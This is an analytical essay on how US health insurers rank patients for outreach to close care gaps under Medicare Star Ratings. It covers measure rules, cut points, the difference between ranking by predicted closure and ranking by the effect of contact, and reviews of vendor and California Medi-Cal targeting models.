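# Cream-skimming in predictive outreach for closing health care gaps

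## Care gaps, quality ratings and the outreach list

In predictive outreach, a health insurer or medical group uses a statistical model to decide which patients to contact about care they have missed. The practice matters most in the United States, where the government rates private Medicare insurers on the share of their members who get recommended screenings or keep taking prescribed medicines, and pays highly rated insurers more. A care gap is a recommended service, such as a mammogram or a refill, that a patient counted by one of the official measures has not yet received. Insurers have more open gaps than their staff can call about, so they rank the patients. Some models rank them by their predicted likelihood of completing the care. Such a ranking raises concern about cream-skimming, which is choosing the people who will make measured results look good, at the expense of people with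 greater need.

### One patient, one fraction

A hypothetical retired bus driver is 68 in 2025 and had her last colonoscopy in 2013. She belongs to a Medicare Advantage plan, the privately run form of the US public insurance for older and disabled people. She feels well and has no plans for another colonoscopy.

Her insurer counts her using a quality measure, a published rule that defines which patients are eligible for a service and calculates what share of them received it. The rule on colorectal cancer screening belongs to HEDIS, the set of measures that the US National Committee for Quality Assurance maintains for comparing health plans. The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, uses HEDIS results in its ratings. According to CMS's *Medicare 2026 Part C & D Star Ratings Technical Notes* (2025), the denominator is the plan's members aged 50 to 75 on 31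 December of the measurement year, and the numerator is the number of them who had appropriate screening. Cotiviti's *2027 CMS final rule*, a vendor's summary, notes that the measure also covers ages 45 to 49 for care given from 2025 on.

CMS then removes some people from the denominator: anyone who has had colorectal cancer or had their whole colon surgically removed, anyone in hospice or palliative care, and members aged 66 and over who either live long-term in an institution or have both frailty and an advanced illness. None of these exclusions applies to the driver, so she stays in the denominator.

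Several tests would close her gap, and HEDIS counts them for different lengths of time. A colonoscopy counts for ten calendar years, but a stool test for hidden blood counts only for the year in which the patient does it. Her 2013 colonoscopy stopped counting at the end of 2022. A stool test completed on 30 December 2025 would add one to the plan's numerator for 2025, but one completed on 3 January 2026 would not, although the four-day delay makes no medical difference to her.

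CMS does not adjust the rate for case mix (differences in the kinds of people whom plans enrol), so it makes no allowance for members who are hard to find. It does adjust a plan's overall rating for the proportion of low-income and disabled members, but that adjustment depends on who has joined, not on whom the plan calls. Another measure covers plans for people with special needs, which have to assess each member's health every year. These plans report to CMS how many members they were unable to reach, but CMS leaves that number out of the calculation. A member whom nobody could find therefore stays in the denominator and lowers the score as much as a member whom nobody tried to call.

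### Medicines and the 80% line

Suppose the driver also takes a statin, a cholesterol-lowering drug. CMS measures whether patients keep taking statins, diabetes drugs and certain blood pressure drugs by the proportion of days covered (PDC), the share of days in a period on which a patient had the medicine. CMS calculates it from pharmacy claims, which show that she collected the tablets but not whether she took them. Her period begins with her first fill of the year and ends on 31 December, or earlier if she leaves the plan or dies. CMS adjusts for overlapping refills and for stays in hospital or a nursing facility. She counts as adherent if her PDC is 80% or more, and the plan's score is the percentage of patients in the measure who are adherent.

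If she first fills the prescription on 1 March, the period lasts 306 days, so she needs tablets for 245 of them to reach 80% and can miss 61. A patient who misses 62 days counts the same as one who misses 200, and the plan earns nothing extra for moving someone from 82% to 100%. Because missed days cannot be made up, a patient can become unable to reach 80% before the year ends, which affects whom the plan benefits from calling in the autumn.

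CMS also limits the denominator to patients with at least two fills on different dates and a treatment period of at least 91 days. Someone who fills a statin prescription once and never goes back is therefore absent from the adherence measure, and the plan has no adherence gap to close for her. She may well be worse off than a patient with 78% adherence. Separate measures of statin use among people with diabetes or cardiovascular disease include some of these patients. Even so, the adherence measure's rules exclude some patients before any model ranks anyone.

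### From rates to stars

CMS converts each rate into Star Ratings, the one-to-five-star scores it gives private Medicare plans. The rate at which a plan moves from one star level to the next is a cut point. These were the cut points for Medicare Advantage plans with drug coverage in the 2026 ratings, which rest on care given in 2024:

| Measure | Weight | 2 stars from | 3 stars from | 4 stars from | 5 stars from |
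|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorectal cancer screening | 1 | 48% | 60% | 70% | 78% |
| Breast cancer screening | 1 | 58% | 71% | 76% | 84% |
| Adherence, diabetes drugs | 3 | 83% | 86% | 89% | 92% |
| Adherence, blood pressure drugs | 3 | 84% | 88% | 91% | 93% |
| Adherence, statins | 3 | 84% | 88% | 90% | 93% |

The steps differ greatly in size. For a plan that counts 10,000 people in each measure, going from the bottom of three stars to the bottom of four takes 1,000 more people screened for colorectal cancer, or 200 more people adherent to statins. The statin star also counts three times as much in the overall rating, so for the same gain in that rating, the plan has to change the behaviour of about fifteen times as many people through colorectal screening. This comparison is crude because it ignores how hard each change is to bring about, but it gives some idea of why insurers put effort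 into refill calls. According to consultants' analyses cited in RISE's *Star ratings measure set shrinks*, the adherence measures will drop to a weight of 1 in the 2028 ratings and return to 3 the year after.

CMS sets the cut points after the scores are in. For most measures, it takes the scores of all rated contracts (CMS rates each contract separately, and one insurer may hold many), discards extreme outliers, and runs a clustering algorithm. The algorithm looks for four cut points that make scores as similar as possible within each level and as different as possible between levels. CMS runs it ten times, each time leaving out a different tenth of the contracts, and averages the results. Guardrails then stop a cut point on a percentage measure from moving more than five percentage points in a year.

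So a plan's stars depend on how other plans did, and nobody knows the target during the outreach calls. Plans see their own numbers in a preview in August and their preliminary stars in September, according to PQA, the alliance that developed the adherence measures. For the driver's gap, open in 2025, that means August and September 2026, months after the end of the year in which a screening would have counted.

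Cut points for the colorectal screening measure can change sharply from one year to the next. Wakely's *Pointing the Way* (2025), a consultancy's white paper, found that they had fallen for the 2026 ratings by the full five points that the guardrails allow. Parduhn's *Half of Medicare Advantage stars thresholds harder to reach in 2027* (2026) reported that the draft colorectal cut points for the following year were 4 to 11 points higher. It also cited a consultancy's count in which about half of all cut points had become harder to reach, a third had not changed and 17% had become easier. Some colorectal cut points could rise by more than five points probably because CMS exempts new and substantially revised measures from the guardrails, and PQA lists colorectal screening among the new or updated measures for 2027. A plan that had screened 72% of its members would have had four stars under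 the 2026 cut points and three under the draft. An insurer that has experienced such changes has good reason to want every closure it can get before December, including some that turn out to be unnecessary.

### Why four stars matters

The overall rating is a weighted average of the stars on the individual measures, rounded to the nearest half star. Wakely estimates that HEDIS measures made up 26% of the weight in 2026. Colorectal screening is a small part of that, and it keeps its weight of 1 in CMS's *2027 Star Ratings Measures*. Even small parts matter because of the threshold at four stars.

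The ratings determine Medicare's quality bonus payments to insurers, as CMS's *Contract Year 2027 Medicare Advantage and Part D Final Rule* (2026) explains, and also affect plans' rebates. A contract needs at least four stars to get the bonus, which is added to the usual federal payment for each member. Parduhn cites an estimate by KFF, a health policy research organisation, that bonus payments total $12.7 billion. Insurers can spend the money on extra benefits or lower charges to patients, as RISE's *First look at the 2026 Medicare Advantage Star ratings* describes, so losing the bonus can also make a plan harder to sell.

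CMS published the 2027 ratings on 8 October 2026. Nearly 37% of Medicare Advantage contracts with drug coverage (188 contracts) have four stars or more, according to Mundo Now's account of the CMS fact sheet, *Medicare Releases 2027 Star Ratings for Plans* (2026). Those contracts cover about 71% of members, so large contracts did better than small ones, and a great deal of money can depend on whether a single contract reaches four stars. Humana's largest contract, with more than 2 million members, rose from three and a half stars to four, and the company's shares gained as much as 13% that evening, Asianet Newsable reported. Alignment Healthcare's largest contract, which held about 81% of its members, fell from four stars to three and a half, and its shares lost 23%.

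These ratings affect payments in 2028, so whether the driver is screened in the autumn of 2025 affects her insurer's revenue about three years later. The rules may be different for later screenings. CMS decided in April 2026 to remove 11 measures, and in November it proposed to cut the list to 15, as McDermott Will & Schulte's *A Tale Of Two Quality Programs* (2026) describes.

### The call list

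Suppose that in 2025 the driver's contract has 10,000 people in the colorectal measure, and 6,900 of them have been screened. The other 3,100 have open gaps. If the four-star cut point stays at 70%, the plan needs 100 more people to be screened, and any 100 of those 3,100 would be enough.

Outreach calls take staff time, which is limited. Many calls end in voicemail, and some numbers are wrong because members move or change phones without telling their insurer. When a caller reaches a member, she may have to explain the test, find a clinic and arrange a lift home, since colonoscopy usually involves sedation. The year-end deadline makes the staff shortage worse. A patient who agrees to a colonoscopy in early December may not get an appointment before the 31st, so late in the year the plan may prefer to post her a stool kit or spend the staff time on another patient.

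Much of this work falls to medical groups, because the insurer can telephone a patient but the doctor's office orders the test. Insurers typically pass on some of their incentive by paying a practice for each gap it closes or for reaching a target rate, and they send it lists of patients with open gaps. THP Medicare's *2026 Stars Cut Points*, an insurer's resource sheet, lists each measure's weight beside its cut points, which is most useful to people deciding where to put their effort. The contracts are mostly private and their terms vary, so it is hard to tell from outside how strongly the four-star cut point influences any particular practice.

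A model now sorts the 3,100, possibly by likelihood of closure, which is the probability that a patient closes the gap after the plan contacts her. The driver scores low because she has not seen a doctor for two years and her phone number no longer works. Closing her gap would add as much to the numerator as closing that of a man her age whose last colonoscopy stopped counting in January, but he ranks near the top because he sees his doctor every three months and never misses a flu shot.

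### Cream-skimming and ordinary triage

Calling the man before the driver may be triage rather than cream-skimming. Any system with too few staff has to make some people wait. An emergency department treats chest pain before a sprained ankle, and people accept this because the order depends on patients' need and how much treatment can help. A plan is also doing triage if it puts off calling the driver because she already has a colonoscopy booked for next week, or if it puts a very frail patient last because screening would do little for him.

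The difference lies in what the order is based on and who is disadvantaged by it. The relevant standard is unmet need, meaning how much health a patient stands to lose without the missing care and how unlikely she is to get it without help. Both parts matter, because the man with the quarterly appointments may have as much to lose from an undetected tumour as the driver, but his doctor will probably raise the subject at the next visit even if the plan doesn't call. If the plan ranks her below him because his gap is easier to close, and December arrives before anyone has looked for her new number, it has improved its rate to her disadvantage. This can happen without anyone intending it, because a model trained to predict closures will sort patients that way by itself, and the staff who work through the list may never know who was left at the bottom.

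Calling the easy patients first has a serious defence. Suppose that tracing the driver takes as long as reaching six patients with working phones. If none of those six would have had the test without a call, the easy-first list gets six people screened instead of one, and the driver's risk would have to be far higher than theirs to make that the wrong choice. If five of the six were going to have the test anyway, the insurer has given up the driver's screening for one other person's, and its reported rate is no higher than if it had traced her. The insurer sees six calls followed by six screenings in both cases, so it cannot distinguish them by its rate alone. Whether predictive outreach favours people who are easy to count over people who most need the care depends on which case is closer to the truth, and how often.

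## What a ranking by likelihood of closure selects for

An insurer can't observe what the people it called would have done without the call, but it can estimate this. A ranking that uses the estimate can put quite different people at the top than a ranking by likelihood of closure does.

### Three rankings of the same patients

For each patient with an open gap there are two probabilities to consider. The baseline likelihood, p0, is the chance that she closes the gap by the deadline if nobody contacts her. The likelihood of closure, p1, is the chance that she closes it if somebody does. The effect of contact is the difference, p1 − p0. Let b stand for the health benefit to her of closing the gap, in whatever unit the plan can defend. A plan with a fixed number of calls might then sort its list in any of these ways:

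- by p1, which favours patients who are likely to close after a call;
- by p1 − p0, which favours patients whose chances a call improves most;
- by b(p1 − p0), which favours patients for whom a call does the most expected good.

In *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) give the general rule that an organisation that can treat only some people and wants the best average outcome should treat those with the largest E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X]. Y(1) and Y(0) are a person's outcomes with and without the treatment, and X is what the organisation knows about that person. If Y is 1 for a closed gap and 0 for an open one, this expected difference is p1 − p0. If Y is health, and a call affects health only by closing the gap, the expected difference is b(p1 − p0). Sorting by p1 fits the rule only if the plan credits the call with every closure that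 follows it, which means setting Y(0) to zero for everyone.

Stochastic Solutions, a consultancy that sells models of this kind, calls customers "sure things" if they buy whether or not the firm contacts them, "persuadables" if they buy only when contacted, "lost causes" if they don't buy either way, and "sleeping dogs" if contact puts them off. If calls put nobody off, p0 is the proportion of sure things in a group, p1 − p0 is the proportion of persuadables, and 1 − p1 is the proportion of lost causes. Since p1 includes both sure things and persuadables, a group can rank highest by p1 with hardly any persuadables in it.

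In health care, the label "lost cause" is provisional because it describes how a patient responds to a particular kind of contact. Someone who ignores five phone calls might still return a stool test kit that arrives in the post.

### A worked example

The numbers here are invented. A plan has 1,000 patients with open gaps and enough staff for 300 calls. Patients in group A see their doctors regularly, like the man with the quarterly appointments. Patients in group C are more like the bus driver, and group B falls in between.

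| Group | People | p0 | p1 | p1 − p0 | b | b(p1 − p0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.04 | 1 | 0.04 |
| B | 300 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 2 | 0.30 |
| C | 300 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 5 | 0.40 |

If the plan calls nobody, 240 people in A, 75 in B and 15 in C close their gaps anyway, and the measured rate is 33.0%. Suppose that it sorts by p1 and spends all 300 calls on A. Of the people it calls, 300 × 0.64 = 192 close their gaps. But 300 × 0.60 = 180 of them would have done so without a call, so the calls add 12 closures. The same arithmetic for the other groups gives this:

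| Who gets the 300 calls | Closures after a call | Closures the calls add | Measured rate | Benefit added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, top by p1 | 192 | 12 | 34.2% | 12 |
| B, top by p1 − p0 | 120 | 45 | 37.5% | 90 |
| C, top by b(p1 − p0) | 39 | 24 | 35.4% | 120 |

Calls to C add twice as many closures as calls to A, and ten times the benefit. But a manager who looks only at closures after a call will think that the calls to A are working well and the calls to C are a waste of staff time, because 64% of calls to A are followed by a closure and only 13% of calls to C are.

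### Mistaking a prediction for an effect

Sorting by p1 fails here even for an insurer that cares only about its closure rate. The same 300 calls would add 33 more closures in B than in A, raising the rate by a further 3.3 percentage points. The people in need lose out and the plan gains very little, although cream-skimming is supposed to benefit the plan. The plan has treated p1, a prediction of what people will do after a call, as a measure of what the call achieves.

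Marketing firms have made the same mistake. Radcliffe and Surry, who have a commercial interest in uplift modelling, report in *Real-World Uplift Modelling with Significance-Based Uplift Trees* that US Bank once mailed an offer to the 30% of customers a conventional model had picked and gained almost no extra sales, because those customers would have bought anyway.

Software for the Star Ratings can work in a similar way. CitiusTech's *Member Target Model*, a technical document from a health technology company, describes a logistic regression for each contract and measure. The regression predicts each member's probability of being compliant from age, gender and counts of inpatient visits, outpatient visits, procedures and diagnoses. The software sorts members from highest to lowest probability and targets the first N, where N is the sum of all the predicted probabilities, which is the model's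 expected number of closures. None of the inputs records whether anyone contacted the member, so the prediction is presumably a blend of p0 and p1, weighted by how often the plan had contacted similar people. If the invented plan had called nobody in the previous year, this rule would set N at 330 and take all 330 targets from group A.

A plan can also create this problem through its contracts. Suppose it hires a call centre and credits the centre with every closure among the people it calls. The centre earns 192 credits from A, 120 from B and 39 from C. Its managers may know that most of A's closures would have happened anyway, but they will still do best by sorting on p1. The plan could instead compare the people called with a holdout group of randomly chosen eligible patients who are not contacted, and pay for the difference. B would then be the most profitable group to call.

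### When predicting the outcome is good enough

These numbers were chosen to make the rankings differ, but with real data the rankings may agree. If p0 is the same for everyone, subtracting it leaves the order unchanged. This is most likely when hardly anyone closes the gap unprompted, so that p0 is near zero for everyone. The yearly health assessment in special needs plans may be an example, since few members would think of arranging it themselves. Ranking by p1 also matches ranking by effect if contact has the largest effect on the people most likely to act. Radcliffe and Surry often see this in retail, where marketing seems to have its largest effect on high-spending customers. The ranking by b(p1 − p0) agrees as well only if b is the same for everyone or varies without changing the order. The ranking hardly matters if the plan has enough staff to call everyone.

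Care gaps may not behave like retail. A call can't raise a patient's chances by more than 1 − p0, so someone with a 0.90 chance of refilling a prescription unaided can gain at most ten percentage points. Patients with the lowest chances may also be hard to influence, because a phone call probably won't resolve whatever has kept them away from the doctor. The largest effects would then be among patients with intermediate chances, as in group B. This is a guess, and a health plan would have to check it on its own members.

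Liu and colleagues discuss a different situation in which prediction is enough. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella needs a forecast of rain but no study of umbrellas, because she knows that the umbrella will work. Similarly, if a call closed nearly every gap, p1 would be close to 1 for everybody, and the effect of contact would be close to 1 − p0. The plan could then work from predictions alone, but it would have to reverse the usual order and start with the patients least likely to close their gaps without a call.

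A more practical defence of outcome prediction is that effects are hard to estimate. To estimate them, the plan needs a holdout group and has to subtract one noisy rate from another. If it called a random half of each group in the example and left the other half alone, its estimate for A would have a standard error of about 5 percentage points, while the true effect is 4 points. C's estimated effect would be larger than B's about one time in eight by chance alone. Radcliffe and Surry suggest, as a rule of thumb, that the average effect multiplied by the number of people in each arm should be at least 500. The average effect across the 1,000 patients is 8.5 points, so by this rule the plan would need about 5,900 people to call and as many again to leave alone. It would need only a few dozen records to see that A closes more often than C.

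Fernández-Loría and Provost (2021) take this defence further in *Causal Decision Making and Causal Effect Estimation Are Not the Same*, arguing that good targeting requires only putting the right people on the right side of the cut-off, not estimating effects accurately. A model that put B's effect at 0.30 and C's at 0.02 would be badly wrong about both groups but would still produce the best list for the measured rate. They also describe an advertising dataset of nearly 14 million users where a model trained only on people who had seen no advertisement chose targets at least as well as a model of effects. In the more theoretical *Causal Classification* (2022), they find that predicting outcomes can beat estimating effects when a different threshold partly corrects the bias, when outcomes and effects are correlated, or when there is little data on what would have happened otherwise.

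I think the crux is the correlation.

When data are scarce, a plan has reason to accept a biased ranking if it still roughly follows the order of effects. In the worked example it doesn't, because A has the highest p1 and the smallest effect, and more records of closures would only make the plan more certain of the wrong list. A plan can check its ranking with a moderate amount of data, since Fernández-Loría and Provost note that evaluating a model usually takes much less data than training a good model of effects.

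### When closures differ in value

Ranking by the effect of contact instead of p1 raises the plan's rate and increases the benefit from 12 to 90. But 300 calls to C would have produced even more benefit, with 21 fewer closures. Ranking by effect treats b as equal for everyone, as the measure does. Advertisers face a similar problem, because the customers most influenced by a promotion are not always the most profitable.

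The plan has its own reasons to stop confusing predictions with effects, because stopping would raise its rate. But it has no such reason to take account of b, since moving all 300 calls from B to C would lower its rate by 2.1 points.

The case for calling C depends on how much more a closure is worth in C than in B, which nobody knows very well. Calls to C do more good than calls to B only if that ratio is above 0.15/0.08, or about 1.9. In the example it is 2.5. If it were 1.5, B would be the better list for the patients as well as for the closure rate. The comparison also depends on staff time. At a ratio of 2.5, if a call to C takes a third longer than a call to B, an hour spent on either does the same good. If it takes six times as long, as tracing the driver might, an hour on C does less than a quarter of the good of an hour on B, though still more than an hour on A.

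One could also rank by unmet need, which is roughly b(1 − p0), and ignore whether a call is likely to work. Liu and colleagues accept that there can be strong moral reasons to put the worst-off first even when others would gain more, and they add that baseline risk is much easier to estimate than an effect. They want organisations to make that choice openly. In phone outreach, however, a member with no working number may have the greatest need on the list and still get no help from being ranked first. Her high rank is a good reason to send someone to find her rather than to call again.

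A simpler remedy is to reserve some calls for C. If the plan reserves 100 and gives the other 200 to B, it adds 8 + 30 = 38 closures and a benefit of 40 + 60 = 100. The measured rate is 36.8%. Compared with calling only B, the plan gives up 7 closures and gains 10 units of benefit. It doesn't have to estimate b to do this, but it must judge that 8 closures in C are worth more than 15 in B.

How much those 7 closures matter to the plan depends on the cut point. If the plan knew that four stars would start at 36%, it would need only 30 extra closures. It could then reserve as many as 214 calls for C and still reach four stars, with a benefit of about 111. But CMS sets the cut points afterwards, so a real plan can't tell how many closures it can spare, and a cautious one will want to keep them all.

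Reserving calls for a group can also go wrong. Viviano and Bradic (2020) warn in *Fair Policy Targeting* that fairness rules can leave every group worse off. In their simplest example, a planner who wants two groups to gain equally can achieve this by treating nobody. They propose that the planner first rule out any allocation that could be improved for one group without making the other worse off, then choose the fairest of the rest. By that standard, a plan that can't find enough people in C should release the leftover calls to B. It should also check how staff fill the reserved calls, because they can meet a quota by phoning the easiest people in C or by dialling disconnected numbers.

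### After the 74th missed day

The 80% threshold in the adherence measures can also make closure impossible before the year ends. A patient who starts her statin on 1 January, stays in the plan all year and never goes into hospital needs tablets for 292 of the 365 days to meet the measure. Once she has missed 74 days, she can reach at most 291/365, or 79.7%. From then on, p0 and p1 are both zero for that year, so a call has no effect on closure.

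If a patient fills two 30-day statin prescriptions back to back from 1 January and then stops, her tablets run out on 1 March. Her 74th missed day is 14 May, and after that she can no longer count as a success for the year. Even if the plan helped her take her statin on all 231 remaining days, its rate would not change. Another patient might be heading for 74 missed days in late December when a reminder keeps him to 73. He counts as a full success, although the reminder added only one day of treatment.

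CMS requires two fills before it counts a patient in the measure, so someone who has filled only one 30-day prescription, on 1 January, is not yet in the denominator. If the plan phones her in June and persuades her to start again, she enters the measure with no chance of reaching 80%, and the plan's rate goes down.

The call still helps the patient, however, and may help the plan later. She gets any protection the drug offers on the days she takes it, regardless of her PDC for the year. PDC also resets the following year, so if she is back in the habit by December, she has a better chance of finishing that year above 80%. A plan that counted both years would see a positive effect where a one-year ranking shows none. This argument holds as long as the plan considers results beyond the current year and expects to keep her as a member. Ranking patients by the extra days of treatment a call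 is likely to produce would also keep her on the list.

### Learning from last year's calls

The example so far treats p0 and p1 as known. A real health plan has to estimate them from its records, which depend on whom it called before.

Suppose the two halves of group B differ only in which clinic they use, and last year the plan called everyone in one half and nobody in the other. Of the people called, 40% closed their gaps, compared with 25% of the others. A model trained on data that records closures but not calls will learn that the clinic predicts closure. It will score the two halves at 0.40 and 0.25, so this year's calls will go to the same people as last year's, even though the others rank lower only because nobody called them.

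Past closures can have the same effect on individuals. CitiusTech lists prior gaps and gap closures among its platform's inputs. Someone who was screened after a call last year has a closure on her record, which will probably raise her score this year. The bus driver has no recent closures or visits, and each year that nobody reaches her adds to that history.

Liu and colleagues warn that when models learn from pooled records of people who did and didn't get help, their predictions depend on how the organisation used to distribute that help. Recording who got a call fixes only part of this. If the plan gave all its calls to A last year, it has no called patients in B or C from whom to estimate p1. A holdout group from the top of the list would improve its estimate of p0 in A but not its estimates for C. The plan would also have to call some low-ranked patients at random. In the worked example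 these calls would increase closures, since each one moved from A to C adds 0.04 of a closure, but the plan can't know that until it has made them.

Fernández-Loría and Provost show that biased records can improve decisions if the bias exaggerates an intervention's effect for people on whom it really does have a large effect. This would apply to outreach if the plan had favoured the patients whom calls help most, but in the example it favoured those whom calls help least.

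### Rewarding only what the plan can count

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models what happens when pay depends on only part of a job. An employer pays a worker a fixed sum plus a bonus for each unit of measured performance, but some of the worker's tasks are hard to measure. The bonus makes him work harder and also shifts his attention towards the tasks that earn it. If all the tasks draw on the same pool of effort, he will divide his time between two of them only if a little more effort pays equally well in both. If one task earns nothing, any bonus on the other will lead him to put all his effort into the one that pays.

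So the best bonus may be small. Leaving risk aside, Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula for a worker with one measured and one unmeasured task sets it at B1 − B2(C12/C22). B1 and B2 are the value to the employer of a little more effort on the measured and the unmeasured task. C12/C22, which comes from the worker's costs, is the amount of unmeasured work he drops for each extra unit of measured work. The bonus should therefore be lower when the neglected work is more valuable. They give the example of a home improvement contractor whose client can check whether he finishes on time but not how carefully he works. If careless work is worth nothing to the client, the best contract is a fixed price with no bonus for punctuality.

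In outreach, Medicare is the employer and the insurer is the worker, though the fit isn't exact because CMS can count a closure in C as easily as one in B. It doesn't measure how much the closure is worth to the patient. At equal pay per closure, a call to B yields the plan an average of 0.15 closures and a call to C yields 0.08, so C gets no calls. If a closure in C paid about 1.9 times as much, the plan would have no reason to prefer B, and if pay were proportional to b, it would call C first. The theory doesn't explain the calls to A, because a plan maximising its closure rate would call everyone in B and C before anyone in A. Those calls come from misreading p1, or from contracts that credit every closure after a call.

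Setting the right prices would require agreement on b. Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest other tools for cases like this. An employer can restrict what the worker does, as reserved calls do. It can also give the easily measured tasks to one person and the rest to another. An insurer might pay its callers a bonus for closures and have a separate team on a flat salary trace people like the driver.

Cutting the bonus for everyone is riskier. The result about fixed pay assumes that the worker will do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus and divide it sensibly, as a teacher might who wants to teach more than the exam covers. An insurer with less at stake in its ratings might not call C any more often, and it might call B less.

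## What insurers and vendors say their models rank

Whether real systems repeat the worked example's mistake depends largely on what the model predicts and whether staff start at the top or bottom of the list. Vendors and public agencies sometimes publish both details. Their documents are good evidence of what the designers wanted but much weaker evidence of what happened in practice, since a plan can buy a ranking and ignore it, and product pages are partly advertising.

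### Sorting by probability of compliance

CitiusTech writes that to raise their ratings, insurers "need to identify non-compliant members that are most likely to become compliant". The Member Target Model described earlier ranks members by their probability of compliance and targets the first N, where N is the sum of the probabilities. If a contract has five members with probabilities of 0.9, 0.7, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3, the sum is 3, so the model targets only the first three.

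The rule is sensible as a forecast. If the probabilities are accurate, about three of the five will comply, and the top three are the best guess at which ones. But it is an odd way to build a call list, because N depends neither on how many calls the staff can make nor on how many closures the contract needs to gain a star. The rule also gives shorter lists to contracts with more members who, like the bus driver, are unlikely to comply. A contract with 3,100 open gaps gets 1,240 targets if the average probability is 0.4, but 310 if it is 0.1.

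*On the Impact of Predictive Analytics Driven Disease Management Interventions* describes a Medicare Advantage programme for heart failure that scored members in 16 waves between 2013 and 2016. The programme gave its nurses lists of the members with the highest predicted risk of hospitalisation, up to the number the nurses had time for.

CitiusTech calls its model's output "likelihood of engagement", but the regression predicts compliance. The two can differ, since a member may talk with the caller and never take the test, or take it without talking to anyone. CitiusTech's list of things to monitor includes 14 statistical checks, such as accuracy and the area under the ROC curve (a measure of how well a model separates two groups), and one business measure, "Members Engaged". A model could do well on all of these even if the calls had no effect.

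The software's inputs include hospital stays and diagnoses, so someone with several illnesses and a full medical record might score high. It therefore doesn't necessarily favour healthy people over sick ones. People with few records of any kind are the most likely to rank low, though CitiusTech doesn't publish the coefficients that would confirm this. CitiusTech also recommends adding data on social circumstances and past interactions, so a particular insurer's version may behave differently. The evidence here is a single undated product description, which can't show how common the design is.

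### Adding costs and stars

A University of Chicago project for the insurer Aetna goes further by putting a value on each response. The team describes an engine that "maximizes CMS Star Ratings improvements with cost and capacity constraints". The engine uses machine learning to predict how likely each member is to respond to a call, an email or an assessment. It then estimates what each action costs, how many the plan can carry out, and how much each should add to the Star Ratings, and an optimiser chooses the mix of actions.

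A problem like this is usually written as follows. Let p be the chance that a given member responds to a given kind of contact, s the Stars gain if she does, and c the cost of the contact. Let x be 1 for each contact the plan makes and 0 for each it doesn't. The plan chooses the contacts that maximise the sum of p × s × x, while keeping the sum of c × x within the budget and the number of calls within what the staff can manage.

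If members all have a gap in the same measure and cost the same to contact, s and c drop out and the optimiser ranks them by p, which would give much the same order as a list sorted by likelihood of closure. When members have gaps in different measures, s can change the order a great deal. On the crude comparison made earlier, one more adherent statin patient moved the overall rating about fifteen times as much as one more colorectal screening. A member with a 5% chance of responding to a refill call would then rank above one with a 60% chance of responding to a call about screening, because 0.05 × 15 is 0.75, which is more than 0.60.

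So an optimiser can send staff to people who probably won't respond, if closing their gap is worth enough to the plan. But s measures value to the plan, which may differ from the value to the patient that b measured in the worked example. The cost term also counts against the bus driver, because tracing her takes longer than dialling a working number.

An optimiser makes it easy to reserve calls. The plan could add a constraint that at least 100 of every 300 calls go to members who haven't seen a doctor for two years. The Chicago team mentions only cost and capacity constraints, and doesn't claim that Aetna has used the engine.

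### Looking for people who will miss care

Some vendors instead treat a high predicted risk of missing care as a reason to contact a member. In its sales sheet *HEDIS® & Prevention*, mPulse, which runs outreach for health plans, promises to time contacts "based upon non-compliance risks and volume of open gaps". It also matches the type of contact to the member's risk, steering high-risk, unengaged members towards a primary care doctor, posting stool test kits to members at moderate risk of missing their screening, and promoting screening to lower-risk members who still have a gap.

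mPulse reports that gap closure rose by 7.8 percentage points among members it had flagged as high-risk, and by 17 points among high-risk members who reported barriers to access. It doesn't describe a comparison group for either figure. The larger one also comes from people who had already told somebody about their difficulties, so it probably says little about members whom nobody can reach.

*A Behavioral Science–Based Approach to Engaging the Highest-Risk, Hardest-to-Reach Patients* (AJMC, 2024) promotes the methods of AdhereHealth, an adherence company. It advises plans to look for people "likely to incur higher costs and be less engaged". The signs include repeated hospital stays, haphazard refills, missed cancer screenings, low income and lack of transport. Its practical suggestions include correcting wrong phone numbers and calling low-income members at the time of the month when they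 still have phone minutes left. AdhereHealth claims a 65% engagement rate among 10,000 members whom a national plan had considered unengaged for 6 to 18 months. The article doesn't define engagement or show how many of these members would have engaged without the outreach.

AdhereHealth cites the Star Ratings as the motive for reaching these members, whom it calls the "last mile" to four stars. This is a fair reason not to assume that the ratings always push plans towards easy patients, since a plan that has closed the easy gaps can only gain further from other people. But it may not need many of them. A plan at the bottom of three stars on statins has 1,200 non-adherent patients in every 10,000, and would reach four stars if only 200 of them became adherent. It can look for the one in six who are just under the 80% adherence threshold and leave alone those who stopped taking their tablets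 in spring.

California has built a public system on the same principle and documented it much more fully. The Department of Health Care Services (DHCS) runs Medi-Cal, the state's insurance for people on low incomes. Its *Risk Stratification, Segmentation, and Tiering Transparency Document* (2025) describes ten models, five for adults and five for children, which DHCS trained on eight years of records covering more than 15 million people. Each model predicts whether a member will have at least one bad outcome of a certain kind within 12 months. The kinds are physical health events such as an unplanned hospital admission, mental health and drug crises, underuse of physical care, underuse of mental health care, and unstable housing.

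DHCS added the underuse models to find people whose "lack of utilization makes them appear to be 'low risk'". An adult counts as underusing physical care if, for example, she doesn't see a primary care doctor after a hospital or emergency department visit, or if she has no medical or pharmacy claims for two years and then none in the third. Another outcome is a PDC below 80% for diabetes or blood pressure drugs. The Star Ratings use the same threshold, but DHCS requires only one earlier fill. A patient who fills her prescription once and never returns can therefore count as in need under the DHCS models, although CMS leaves her out of its adherence measures.

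The underuse models would still exclude the bus driver even if she had Medi-Cal as well as Medicare. DHCS leaves out people with both, who make up 17% of its adult members. It has no Medicare claims, so it might wrongly count care that Medicare paid for as care that never happened. It also left out colorectal screening, which it couldn't identify reliably from claims alone.

To turn the scores into a list, DHCS first capped the high-risk tier at about 10% of members, the share it judged health plans could handle. It then divided those places among the models, setting the thresholds so that each model would flag roughly the same share of the people who went on to have its outcome. This protects people whose problems are harder to predict, though DHCS could have chosen thresholds that caught more bad outcomes overall. With the thresholds it chose, the adult high-risk tier included 23% of the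 adults who had any of the outcomes, and about four in seven adults in the tier had one. DHCS also compared how well the tiers worked across groups defined by race, language and sex.

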